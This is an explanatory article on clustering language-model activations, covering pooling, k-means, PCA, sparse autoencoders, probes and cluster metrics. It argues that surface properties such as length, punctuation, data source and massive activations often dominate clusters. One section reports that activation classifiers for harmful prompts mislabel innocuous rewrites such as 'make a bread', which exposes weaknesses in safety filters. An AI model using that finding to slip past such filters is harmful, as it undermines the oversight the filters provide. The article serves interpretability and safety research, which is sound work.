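# Clusters in Model Activations: Real Concepts or Surface Differences in the Data

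## What does it mean to cluster a model's activations?

A language model is a neural network that turns each piece of a text into a long list of numbers, called an activation, which it updates at every stage of processing. Clustering sorts activations into groups by how close together they are, without labels that define the groups in advance. Researchers usually do this to learn which concepts a model has acquired. If the activations for contracts fall into one group and those for recipes into another, the model may be distinguishing law from cooking, but contracts are also longer than recipes, use rarer words and come from different websites, and any of these differences could produce the same two groups.

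Here, a concept is a property of an input's meaning, or of the task, that the model represents and that holds across wordings, formats and sources. A surface property is a feature of the text that one can measure without understanding it, such as length, word frequency or the dataset it came from. The two can be hard to tell apart. For example, suppose a researcher takes harmful prompts from one dataset and harmless prompts from another, runs both through a model, and sees two groups in the activations. The groups may reflect harmfulness, or they may reflect other differences between the datasets, such as topic, length or how many prompts end with a question mark.

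### How a text becomes a vector

A model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector called its embedding. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, these vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the running vector at each token as a residual stream: every layer reads from it and adds its result back in. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from the current and earlier tokens, and a feedforward block, which works on each token separately. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$ is

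$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid},l} + \mathrm{FFN}^l(x_i^{\text{mid},l}), \qquad x_i^{\text{mid},l} = x_i^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^l(X_{\le i}^{l-1}).$$

This $x_i^l$ is the activation. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

Since layers only add to the stream, the token's embedding remains a term in the sum at every depth, and what a layer writes persists unless a later layer deletes it. An activation from the middle of a model can therefore encode both the token's identity and what the model has computed about the meaning, and a clustering method receives both together. Elhage and colleagues also point out that rotating the whole space, along with the weights that read from it, would not change the model's behaviour. The architecture therefore gives individual coordinates no special role, so researchers mostly look for directions and regions.

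A text of $T$ tokens leaves $T$ activations at each layer. Some studies cluster these token by token. To compare whole texts, a researcher needs one vector per text, and the step that produces it is called pooling. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) compares the two commonest rules:

$$\bar h_{\text{last}} = h_T, \qquad \bar h_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t.$$

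The last token's activation is a reasonable summary because each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the final position has access to the entire text. An average treats all tokens equally and dilutes signals that appear in only a few. A third rule, max pooling, keeps the largest value in each dimension and is more sensitive to outliers. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026) tested all three on sentences from company reports and news. Last-token pooling worked best for recognising environmental content, and max pooling worked best for social and governance content.

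Pooling also affects which surface properties the vectors reflect. If every harmless prompt ends in a question mark and every harmful one in a full stop, the last-token vector is the activation at that mark, whereas an average over forty tokens gives the mark a weight of one fortieth.

### Grouping without labels

The simplest clustering method is k-means. It takes a set of vectors and a number $k$ that the researcher chooses, and it returns $k$ groups $S_1,\dots,S_k$, each with a centroid $\mu_i$, the mean of its members. The objective is to make

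$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{x\in S_i}\lVert x-\mu_i\rVert^2$$

as small as possible. The usual algorithm starts from $k$ guessed centroids, assigns each vector to the nearest one, recomputes the means, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. It may settle on a grouping that is not the best one, and a different start can give different groups. It also returns $k$ groups whether or not the data contain any. Names come afterwards. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) applies k-means to token activations from each layer of models of program code, then matches the clusters to syntactic categories and has GPT-4o, a separate language model, describe them. That produced 1,724 raw labels, which the researchers reduced to 43 tags by manual filtering and frequency analysis. Nothing in the k-means objective had referred to any of the 43.

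Principal component analysis (PCA) returns axes rather than groups. It takes the same vectors, subtracts their mean $\bar x$, and looks for the direction of unit length along which they vary most:

$$w_1 = \arg\max_{\lVert w\rVert=1}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(w\cdot(x_i-\bar x)\bigr)^2.$$

This direction is the first principal component, or PC1. The second is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to PC1, and so on. The output is an ordered list of directions and each input's coordinate along them. People often first notice activation clusters in a plot of the first two coordinates. *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (2024) used such plots for eight sets of queries, harmful and harmless, each without a safety prompt and with one of three. The plots showed that the safety prompts moved queries in similar directions, usually towards more refusal. The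 viewer picks out the groups in such a plot by eye or by the colours assigned to the points. PC1 captures whatever varies most across the inputs, whether or not it relates to meaning.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from a different picture of the data. On the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, by giving each a direction and using only a few at a time. An SAE is a second, smaller network that tries to recover those directions. For an activation $x$ it computes a vector of coefficients $z$, most of them zero, and rebuilds $x$ from them:

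$$z = f(W^{\text{enc}}x + b^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W^{\text{dec}}z + b^{\text{dec}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1\bigr].$$

Here $f$ is a function such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The first term of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ penalises reconstruction errors, the second penalises the use of many coefficients, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) trained its SAEs on a loss of this form. Some later variants drop the second term and keep only the largest few coefficients. A trained SAE provides a dictionary of directions, the columns of $W^{\text{dec}}$, and a short list of the directions active on each activation. An SAE feature is one direction together with the inputs that activate it. The dictionaries are large. In *Sanity Checks for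 Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries with 73,728 directions, 32 times the number of dimensions in the activation, on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google.

SAE features are clusters in a loose sense, since each picks out a set of inputs, but one activation belongs to many of these sets. k-means is the extreme case in which a single dictionary entry, the centroid, represents the whole activation. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) treats k-means centroids and SAE directions as alternative vectors for representing a concept.

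Density-based methods such as HDBSCAN group points that lie in dense regions and leave the rest unassigned. The researcher sets a minimum cluster size rather than the number of clusters. Distances between points tend to become similar in very high dimensions, so people often reduce the number of dimensions first, and the clusters then depend on that step too.

### Directions learned from labels

k-means, PCA, SAEs and HDBSCAN are unsupervised. A probe, by contrast, is a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to predict a property from activations. A linear probe usually has the form $p(y=1\mid x)=\sigma(w\cdot x+b)$, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $w$ is the direction that best predicts the label. High accuracy on fresh examples shows that the activations carry information correlated with the property. As Ferrando and colleagues stress, it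 does not show that the model uses this information for its own predictions.

The difference-of-means direction is simpler still. It is the average activation of the positive examples minus the average of the negative ones:

$$v = \bar x_{+} - \bar x_{-}.$$

Ferrando and colleagues list this among unsupervised methods, but it requires labels for which side each example belongs to, so it is better grouped with probes.

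With labels, a researcher can study a chosen property even when it accounts for very little of the variation in the activations, but labels don't separate that property from others correlated with it. Suppose harm shifts an activation by a vector $a$, each extra token of length shifts it by $b$, and the harmful prompts are on average $\Delta$ tokens longer than the harmless ones. The difference between the two groups' mean activations is then $v = a + \Delta b$. More data from the same two datasets won't separate the terms, because the harmful prompts will still be longer on average.

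### Measuring how good a grouping is

Some measures compare clusters with known labels. Purity gives each cluster the label most common in it and reports the share of inputs that this gets right. Take 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, and two clusters that each hold 45 of one kind and 5 of the other: purity is 0.90. Purity rises as clusters get smaller, and it reaches 1 if every prompt has a cluster to itself. The adjusted Rand index avoids this. It looks at pairs of inputs, counts how often the clustering and the labels agree on whether the pair belongs together, and corrects for chance:

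$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{\text{agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{\text{maximum agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}.$$

It is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random grouping. The two clusters above score 0.64, and a hundred clusters of one prompt each score 0. Neither measure can distinguish between two labels that divide the prompts the same way. If all the harmful prompts come from one dataset and all the harmless ones from another, the scores against "harm" and against "source" are identical.

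The silhouette score measures how compact and distinct clusters are, but not what they represent. It needs no labels. For each point, let $a$ be its mean distance to the other members of its own cluster and $b$ its mean distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, averaged over all points. It ranges from −1 to 1. As a rule of thumb, an average above 0.7 is strong and one between 0.25 and 0.5 is weak, though high values are hard to reach in high-dimensional spaces.

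Explained variance applies to methods that rebuild the activations, above all SAEs:

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\mathbb{E}[x]\rVert^2}.$$

An explained variance of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than guessing the average every time. A good score does not guarantee that an SAE has found the true directions in the data. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some active far more often than others, and trained four kinds of SAE on them. All four reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them among the most frequently active.

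AUROC is the probability that a score, such as a probe's output, is higher for a random positive example than for a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) used AUROC to compare 19 pooling rules across 17 concepts and three models. The best rule averaged 0.780 and last-token pooling averaged 0.764, with wider gaps on concepts of medium difficulty.

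How Agarwal built the examples matters more here than the ranking. For seven of the concepts, such as hedging and causation, each negative example is the positive passage with the relevant markers removed or replaced, and the two differ in length by at most 25 tokens. For the other ten, the negatives come from different sources, so they can differ from the positives in other ways. All six concepts on which every pooling rule scored above 0.90 are among those ten. Five of the seven concepts with matched pairs stayed near chance. The other differences may explain the high scores, but an academic tone may also be easier to detect than a causal link, and Agarwal drew each concept from at least three domains to limit the effect of source.

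### What a cluster can reflect

If the two groups of prompts reflect the concept of harm, harmful prompts in new wordings and from new sources should fall in the harmful group, and harmless prompts should fall outside it even when they resemble harmful ones in form.

The groups may instead reflect a surface property that the model does represent, such as the difference between a question and a command. A text's format helps a model predict the next token, since a numbered item is often followed by another. Whether such a cluster is trivial depends on the research question. It is a real finding for someone studying how models keep track of format, but it is worse than useless for someone building a filter for dangerous requests, because the filter will appear to work while detecting only the surface property.

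The groups may instead be an artefact of the method or of how the data were collected. For example, k-means with $k=2$ will split a single round cloud of points in half. A researcher who collects only very short and very long prompts will also see two clumps, even though medium-length prompts would have filled the gap between them.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested which of these readings fits the harmful-prompt case. They trained classifiers on last-token activations to separate malicious prompts from benign ones in other datasets, and accuracy always exceeded 98%. A naive Bayes classifier that saw only counts of words and short phrases mostly exceeded 95%. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content with something innocent while keeping the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The activation classifiers still labeled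 most of these prompts malicious, and accuracy on them fell to between 8% and 37%. When GPT-4o rephrased the innocent prompts, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%. In PCA plots, the innocent versions grouped with the malicious originals, so the visible groups did not reflect whether a prompt was harmful, although a plot of two components can miss a difference along a third.

The models still seem to have had a concept of harm. When Wang and colleagues directly asked the same models whether prompts were safe, the models answered correctly at least 96% of the time. Telltale words may have helped there too, because that test used the original datasets. Even so, a group in the activations can fail to track a concept that the model is able to apply.

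Wording does not explain everything either. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) grouped the activations of 1,176 harmful prompts from five benchmarks and 1,176 harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, without using the labels. Base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, separated some of the harmful prompts by topic, though not cleanly, and the tuned models did better. The study also ran k-means on the words alone, weighted by how distinctive they are, with the same number of clusters. Only 27% of the harmful prompts landed in clusters with no harmless members. This is compatible with the 95% that naive Bayes reached, because naive Bayes used labels to learn which words mattered and k-means had no labels. The low figure makes vocabulary a poor explanation for the groups in the tuned models. The source of the prompts could still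 explain them, since every harmless prompt came from Alpaca and weighted word counts largely ignore length, punctuation and word order.

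## Why do unsupervised methods find the largest difference in the data?

PCA maximises variance, and k-means and SAEs minimise squared error. A property is therefore likely to dominate their output if it is common and shifts activations by a large amount, whether it concerns a text's meaning or its closing punctuation. A simple model of activations shows when a surface property will dominate instead of a concept.

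### Two properties competing for PC1

Suppose each activation is random noise plus contributions from two yes/no properties:

$$x = \varepsilon + s_1 d_1 u_1 + s_2 d_2 u_2.$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if the input has property $i$ and 0 if it does not, $u_i$ is a direction of unit length, and the separation $d_i$ is how far the property moves the activation. The two directions are at right angles, the properties are independent, and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. If a share $p_i$ of inputs has property $i$, then $s_i$ has variance $p_i(1-p_i)$, and the separation multiplies this by $d_i^2$. Along any unit direction $w$ the variance is

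$$\sigma^2 + p_1(1-p_1)d_1^2\,(w\cdot u_1)^2 + p_2(1-p_2)d_2^2\,(w\cdot u_2)^2.$$

The two squared terms $(w\cdot u_i)^2$ add up to at most 1, so the total is greatest when all the weight is on the property with the larger $p(1-p)d^2$. PC1 is then exactly that property's direction, with no component along the other's, even if the two values of $p(1-p)d^2$ are nearly equal.

Suppose half the inputs end in a question mark, and this surface property separates the mean activations of the two groups by $d=3$. It adds $0.25\times 9 = 2.25$ to the variance. A concept that occurs in 1% of inputs with $d=10$ adds only $0.0099\times 100 = 0.99$, so PC1 aligns with the question-mark difference. Yet the concept is easier to detect. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, a threshold halfway between the concept's two group means is five standard deviations from each and misclassifies almost no inputs.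 A halfway threshold for question marks misclassifies about 7%.

The outcome also depends on how the researcher collects the data. If the concept occurs in 2.5% of inputs instead of 1%, it adds 2.44 to the variance, enough to determine PC1, although nothing in the model has changed. In a dataset with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, it would add 25. A clean split between 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts is therefore weak evidence that harm accounts for much of the variation in ordinary use.

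PC1 may align with neither property, because real noise is not equal in all directions. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 in some direction, the variance there is 4, more than the $1+2.25=3.25$ along the question-mark direction.

### When the properties are correlated

In most datasets the concept and the surface property occur together more or less often than chance. Write $A$ and $B$ for the variances that the surface property and the concept add, and $r$ for the correlation between the two properties. PC1 then lies between their directions, at an angle $\theta$ from the surface property's, where

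$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2r\sqrt{AB}}{A-B}.$$

Suppose the question mark and the concept each occur in half the inputs, with $d=3$ for the question mark and $d=2$ for the concept, so that $A=2.25$ and $B=1$. If they agree on 90% of inputs, $r$ is 0.8 and $\theta$ is about 31°. Ignoring noise, a question mark raises an input's PC1 coordinate by 2.6, and the concept raises it by 1.0. A cut at the average coordinate therefore sorts the inputs purely by question mark. It still matches the concept labels on 90% of inputs, so only the other 10% can show that the cut follows the question mark instead of the concept.

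When the two features are perfectly correlated, PC1 points along $d_1u_1+d_2u_2$, which is also the difference-of-means direction. A rare concept has much less effect on PC1. In the original example, even if the concept occurs only in prompts that end with a question mark, PC1 tilts by only 7°.

### Rescaling the activations

Variance depends on units. Halving the scale along the question-mark direction reduces its contribution from 2.25 to 0.56, and PC1 switches to the concept. Researchers often standardise activations by dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, which stops one coordinate with very large values from dominating. But properties rarely line up with single coordinates, so it is hard to predict which properties will then account for a larger share of the variance. Whitening goes further and gives every direction the same variance, which makes PC1 arbitrary.

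A more selective option is to remove the dominant difference. In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) cluster the activations to find the most "salient" groups, meaning those separated along high-variance directions. They then subtract each group's mean and divide by its standard deviation. They developed the method for cases such as prompts with irrelevant random words added. In the two-property model, subtracting the mean of each question-mark group removes that property's contribution, and PC1 becomes the concept. If the properties are correlated, this also removes some of the concept. In the example with 90% agreement, the concept's variance falls from 1 to 0.36.

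### What changes with k-means

With $k=2$, k-means usually gives the same answer as PC1. It minimises the squared distances within clusters, which maximises those between clusters because the two add up to a fixed total. Splitting the inputs by property $i$ accounts for $p_i(1-p_i)d_i^2$ of that total per input, which again gives 2.25 for one property and 0.99 for the other. Splitting a bell-shaped cloud in half accounts for about 64% of the variance in the direction of the split, so k-means will split the data along a direction with no groups if the noise there is large enough.

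K-means is more likely to give a rare concept its own cluster when there are more clusters. With $k=3$ and noise of standard deviation 1, giving the concept's 1% of inputs their own cluster accounts for a further 0.97, whereas halving one of the two large clusters accounts for only 0.32. The advantage of k-means over PCA grows with the number of surface properties. Ten independent properties that each add 2.25 would push the concept down to the eleventh principal component. In k-means, splitting a cluster that holds half the inputs accounts for only half as much as splitting the whole dataset, and splitting one that holds a quarter accounts for a quarter as much. The concept would therefore get its own cluster at about $k=5$, provided that one of the starting centroids is close enough to the concept's inputs.

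### Why simple properties often have large separations

The calculation takes the separations as given. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, studied how they arise. One of their networks received 32 binary inputs and learned to report the value of one input, which is easy, and whether the sum of four others was odd, which is hard. It did both with perfect accuracy on new examples. But in the last layer before the output, the easy property explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%, according to *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025).

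A plot of the first two principal components shows two clusters, defined entirely by the easy property. When the researchers kept only those two components, the network still answered the easy question perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one fell to chance and stayed there until they kept at least four. The network did use its representation of the hard property, because moving activations along the direction for that property flipped its answers to the hard question and left its answers to the easy one unchanged.

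Part of the gap arises because networks learn easy properties first. Training on the hard task first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. A network can also represent the hard property in several forms that are not linear transformations of each other, which spreads its variance over more directions. A property present in 10% of training inputs also explained less variance than an equally difficult one present in 50%. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that networks learn common properties earlier because they get more updates from them. But part of that difference would remain even if the network separated inputs with and without each property by the same distance. The variance from that separation is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the property's frequency. This is 0.25 for the common property and 0.09 for the rare one, a ratio of 2.8.

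A property that is easy to compute is not necessarily a surface property, though text length and punctuation are surely easier to compute than harmfulness. The easiest property is also not always the one a network represents most strongly. In images of single objects, one type of network represented shape more strongly than colour, even though it learned colour first. In transformers that classified artificial English sentences, sentence structure explained the most variance at the end of the encoder, the part that reads the input, while the identity of particular nouns explained the most just before the output. These networks were small and learned artificial tasks, so the results may not carry over to large language models.

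SAEs are also biased towards high-variance properties, as Lampinen and colleagues point out, because leaving a property out of the dictionary adds its variance, $p(1-p)d^2$, to the reconstruction error. The sparsity penalty partly offsets this bias, because rarely active directions add little to the penalty. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, most SAEs recovered few directions beyond the most frequent, so the offset was evidently too small.

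### Why the data alone cannot identify a concept

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no objective, whether variance or another, can in general pick out the true properties. They assume that hidden factors $z_1,\dots,z_m$, such as an object's shape and position, generate the data $x$, and that a method sees only $x$. The goal is a disentangled representation, in which changing one factor changes one part of the representation.

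The theorem applies to two or more independent, continuous factors, with density $p(z)=\prod_i p(z_i)$. It states that there are infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$ for which $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, while

$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j}\neq 0 \quad\text{almost everywhere, for all } i \text{ and } j.$$

Each new factor therefore depends on all the old ones. For example, if $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent standard normal variables, so are $(z_1+z_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(z_1-z_2)/\sqrt2$. A generator that uses the first pair can be adjusted to use the second and still produce identical data. A representation that is disentangled for one pair is entangled for the other, and we can't tell from the data $x$ which pair is the true one.

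The theorem does not cover yes/no properties, which have no density, but a similar ambiguity exists for them. Suppose "is harmful" and "ends in a question mark" are independent and each holds for half the prompts. If we replace "is harmful" with "exactly one of the two holds", the new pair is also independent and balanced. If a network could turn properties into activations in any way, the activations would give no reason to prefer either pair, but they do give a reason to prefer the original pair if each property adds its own vector. The four combinations then form the corners of a parallelogram, and "exactly one of the two holds" is true at two opposite corners, which no single direction can separate from the other two.

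Recovering the factors therefore requires assumptions about both the method and the data, and Locatello and colleagues stress that real data may have structure that fits the right assumptions. They cite an older result that a method can recover independent factors if the data are a linear mixture of them and the factors are not normally distributed. SAEs similarly assume that features are linear directions and that few are active at once. The theorem does not imply that SAEs must fail on language models, or that they will find surface properties instead of concepts. It also applies only to methods that just observe $x$, whereas a researcher can rewrite a prompt or alter an activation and see what changes.

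The same paper tested the methods of the time by training more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets with known factors. The researchers used six methods, with six settings per method and 50 random starts per setting. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores on average. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random start. The researchers found no reliable way to pick out the good runs without labels.

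### X-rays, annotations and Clever Hans

Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to do arithmetic. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was responding to unintentional cues from its handler (*Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*). Machine-learning researchers use the name for models that give right answers for the wrong reasons. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) looked for the effect in models that learn without task labels.

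Their first test used PubMedCLIP, a network trained on radiology images and their captions, without labels for COVID-19. They trained a linear classifier on its representation to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Most of the negative images came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which supplied no positive ones. All the positive images and the remaining negative ones came from a more varied collection on GitHub. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on positive and negative images, was 88.6%. The classifier got every NIH image right, but its balanced accuracy on the GitHub images was 75.2%, and it wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the negative ones. There were only 25 of these negative images, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 23% to 59%.

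The researchers then traced which parts of two images made their representations similar. For pairs of COVID-positive scans, these were largely text-like annotations on the images. In a two-dimensional plot of the representation, the clusters matched the images' source better than their diagnosis. The high overall score came partly from telling the sources apart, as with harmful and harmless prompts from different datasets.

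Diagnosis and source were strongly correlated in that dataset, so the choice of images might explain the result. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, avoided most of this problem. They used 2,000 tissue images from five cancer types and five medical centres, covering 20 of the 25 possible combinations. For each image, they found the 50 nearest neighbours in a model's representation, then divided the number with the same cancer type by the number from the same centre. Two random images would match on type as often as on centre, about 21% of the time, so a ratio below 1 means the centre has more influence.

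Nine of the ten models scored below 1, and the best scored 1.2. A linear classifier using the representations of one model, Phikon-v2, predicted the medical centre with 99% accuracy and the cancer type with 83%. Centres differ in how they stain and scan tissue, and these differences evidently shift the representations more than cancer type does.

### The defect detector

The second test by Kauffmann and colleagues used photographs of factory products. Their detector, D2Neighbors, stores images of defect-free products and scores a new image by its squared pixel distance to the closest ones. On five kinds of product it reached an average F1 score of 0.92, where F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of defects found. The researchers then switched to image-shrinking software that smooths out fine noise. Although this improved the images, F1 fell to 0.80, and the share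 of defects that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%.

Squared distance adds up differences over the whole image, so faint differences everywhere can outweigh a large one in a single place. If a defect changes 100 pixels by 1 unit each and wood grain changes all 50,176 pixels by 0.05, the defect adds 100 to the squared distance and the grain adds about 125. Smoothing removes much of the grain's share, which can lower a defective product's score below the alarm threshold.

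The effect of the grain therefore depends on the choice of distance. In this example, the grain adds about 2,500 with absolute differences instead of squared ones, and 0.3 with fourth powers. The measured drops in F1 follow the same order, from 0.93 to 0.74 with absolute differences and from 0.91 to 0.83 with fourth powers. Blurring all images before training removed the fine detail and kept F1 at 0.93 after the change of software.

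### Is the method or the data to blame?

Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that these failures come less from the data than from the learning method. The defect detector supports them, since all three versions used the same images and differed only in the distance. An earlier paper from the group, *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues, 2020), gives a theoretical reason why more data may not help. A common detector estimates how densely normal examples surround a new one. Since distances become nearly equal in high dimensions, the detector's score $o(x)$ reduces to

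$$o(x)\approx \lVert x-\bar x\rVert^2 + \text{constant},$$

where $\bar x$ is the mean of the normal examples. The detector measures only how far an input is from the average, in whatever respect it differs, and further examples would just give a more precise average.

The evidence on learned representations is less clear. The 2024 study trained classifiers for types of truck and fish on four image representations. Three of these were learned without class labels. CLIP learned by matching images to captions, and SimCLR and Barlow Twins learned by matching altered versions of the same image. Many photographs of garbage trucks carry a text logo, so the researchers added a similar logo to every truck image. They tested the fish classifiers on images that include people, rebalanced so that the presence of a person no longer helped identify the species. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

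| Representation | Trucks | Trucks with logo | Fish | Fish with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Supervised | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

Only CLIP lost much accuracy to the logo, and 55% of its errors on those images were "garbage truck". SimCLR and Barlow Twins lost more accuracy than CLIP on images of fish with people. The researchers attribute this to training on crops, in which a person at the centre of the picture is enough to recognise that two crops come from the same image. The pattern fits their claim that each method has its own weakness. But CLIP also learned from different data, captioned images from the internet, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the method from that of the data.

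Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, trained CLIP models with the same settings on different subsets of LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned web images. They found text in 55% of the collection's images, and about 15% of all caption words also appeared in the picture, or 30% counting near matches. Models trained on captions that repeat the text in the image became good at spotting text but lost most of their ability to handle new image tasks. This shows that the data can produce text spotting, though it doesn't prove that the data caused it in the original CLIP, which was trained on another dataset. CLIP's objective rewards any feature that helps match an image to its caption, and text in the picture helps only if captions repeat it.

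Training data also seem to matter for pathology models. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites an analysis of 20 such models by Kömen and colleagues. In that analysis, models with more training data tended to be more robust to differences between medical centres, with a correlation of 0.69. Those models may also be larger or use better training methods, so the correlation does not isolate the effect of data. None of the models was fully robust, and accuracy still dropped between centres after the researchers standardised the stain colours and corrected the representations for centre.

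## Which surface properties take up most of the variation in activations?

In many language models, the largest difference among activations separates a few tokens, usually including the first one in the text, from the rest. Linear probes can also recover a token's frequency, its position, how much text remains and how uncertain the model is about the next token, but these properties account for much less of the variance in raw activations.

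### Massive activations

A massive activation is an extremely large value in a few dimensions of the activation at certain tokens. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how these values arise in Llama and Qwen, two families of open models. One or two early blocks write them into the residual stream, and they persist through the middle layers until one of the last layers adds values of similar size and opposite sign. The affected dimensions always spike together and in nearly fixed proportions, so the activations at these tokens all point in almost the same direction, whatever the tokens are.

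In Llama 2 7B the source is a feed-forward block in the second layer. Each block first normalises its input, which means rescaling it to a fixed length. If $h$ is the normalised input, the block's output in an affected dimension $k$ is approximately

$$\lambda_k\,(s\cdot h)^2,$$

where $\lambda_k$ is very large and $s$ is a direction that all the affected dimensions share. Only a token whose activation lies close to $s$ triggers the spike. The first token nearly always does. It can attend only to itself, so the attention blocks apply the same linear map to it in every text, and that map moves it towards $s$. When the researchers put each item of the vocabulary in first position, at least 98% of items produced massive activations in all seven models tested, though they rarely did so later in a text. Full stops and newlines can also produce them, because some early attention heads attend mostly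 to the token itself there.

The formula assumes that the block's activation function leaves its input almost unchanged at these tokens, but *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this holds in only a few models, and that the value of a single input dimension switches the spike on. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also reports that massive activations appear abruptly in one layer and then keep a stable direction.

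Tokens with massive activations often become attention sinks, which receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. Normalisation shrinks their activations to a nearly constant vector, which later attention heads can use as a default target. But one can occur without the other. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, adding a normalisation step after each block cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520. Sinks stayed almost as common, going from 46% to 45% by one measure, and the model predicted text slightly better.

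### How much variance they take up

A single very long vector is enough to dominate a text's activations. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved a lower bound. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's activation, $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of the others, and $\alpha$ a number from 0 to 1 that measures how well the others align with the first. The share of the total squared length that lies along the strongest direction is then at least

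$$\frac{M+\alpha R}{M+R}.$$

If the first activation is 100 times as long as each of 100 others, its direction accounts for at least 99% of their total squared length, even if the others are all perpendicular to it ($\alpha=0$). In Llama 3 8B, researchers removed what the first layer's feed-forward block adds at the first token. The massive activation did not form, the attention sinks disappeared, and the activations no longer collapsed onto one direction.

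The bound applies to a single text and, unlike PCA, doesn't subtract the mean. The formula $p(1-p)d^2$ from the two-property model gives a similar answer for PCA. Suppose one token in 76 has a massive activation, and its distance from the mean of the other tokens is 50 times their typical distance from that mean. It adds about 32 times as much variance as all the other tokens together, so PC1 accounts for about 97% of the total.

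Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, used Wikipedia text to measure how much of the variance in activations the first principal component (PC1) accounts for in the middle layers of ten models. Its share ranged from 70% in Gemma-2-9B to 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, and was 97% in both GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Training makes PC1's share this large. In three copies of Pythia-160M, a small open model, with random weights, the share stayed at roughly 4–5% at every layer. In the trained model, it was 5% in the embeddings, 59% after layer 2 (counting from 0), 93% after layer 3 and only 6% after the final normalisation.

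Dropping the first token, a common remedy, works in only some models. Delisle and Tan refitted PC1 after each exclusion, on texts of up to 128 tokens. The table shows the percentage of the variance that PC1 explains.

| Model | All tokens | Without first token | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7 | 91.6 | 91.6 |
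| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5 | 66.7 | 14.9 |

Special tokens are markers such as the one that Llama's tokeniser puts at the start of every text. Delisle and Tan dropped the first token from Llama's activations and found that PC1 then held 3% of the variation with that marker switched on, but 91% with it switched off. A researcher can therefore get opposite results from the same model by changing a tokeniser setting.

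The remedy fails when later tokens also have massive activations. In at least one model family where this happens, excluding activations by size is more reliable. Delisle and Tan removed activations more than five times the median length from an early layer of Qwen3-8B. This removed only 0.8% of the activations but cut PC1's share of the variance from 99.7% to 2.9%. Massive activations also distort the training and scoring of SAEs.

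### What PC1 predicts

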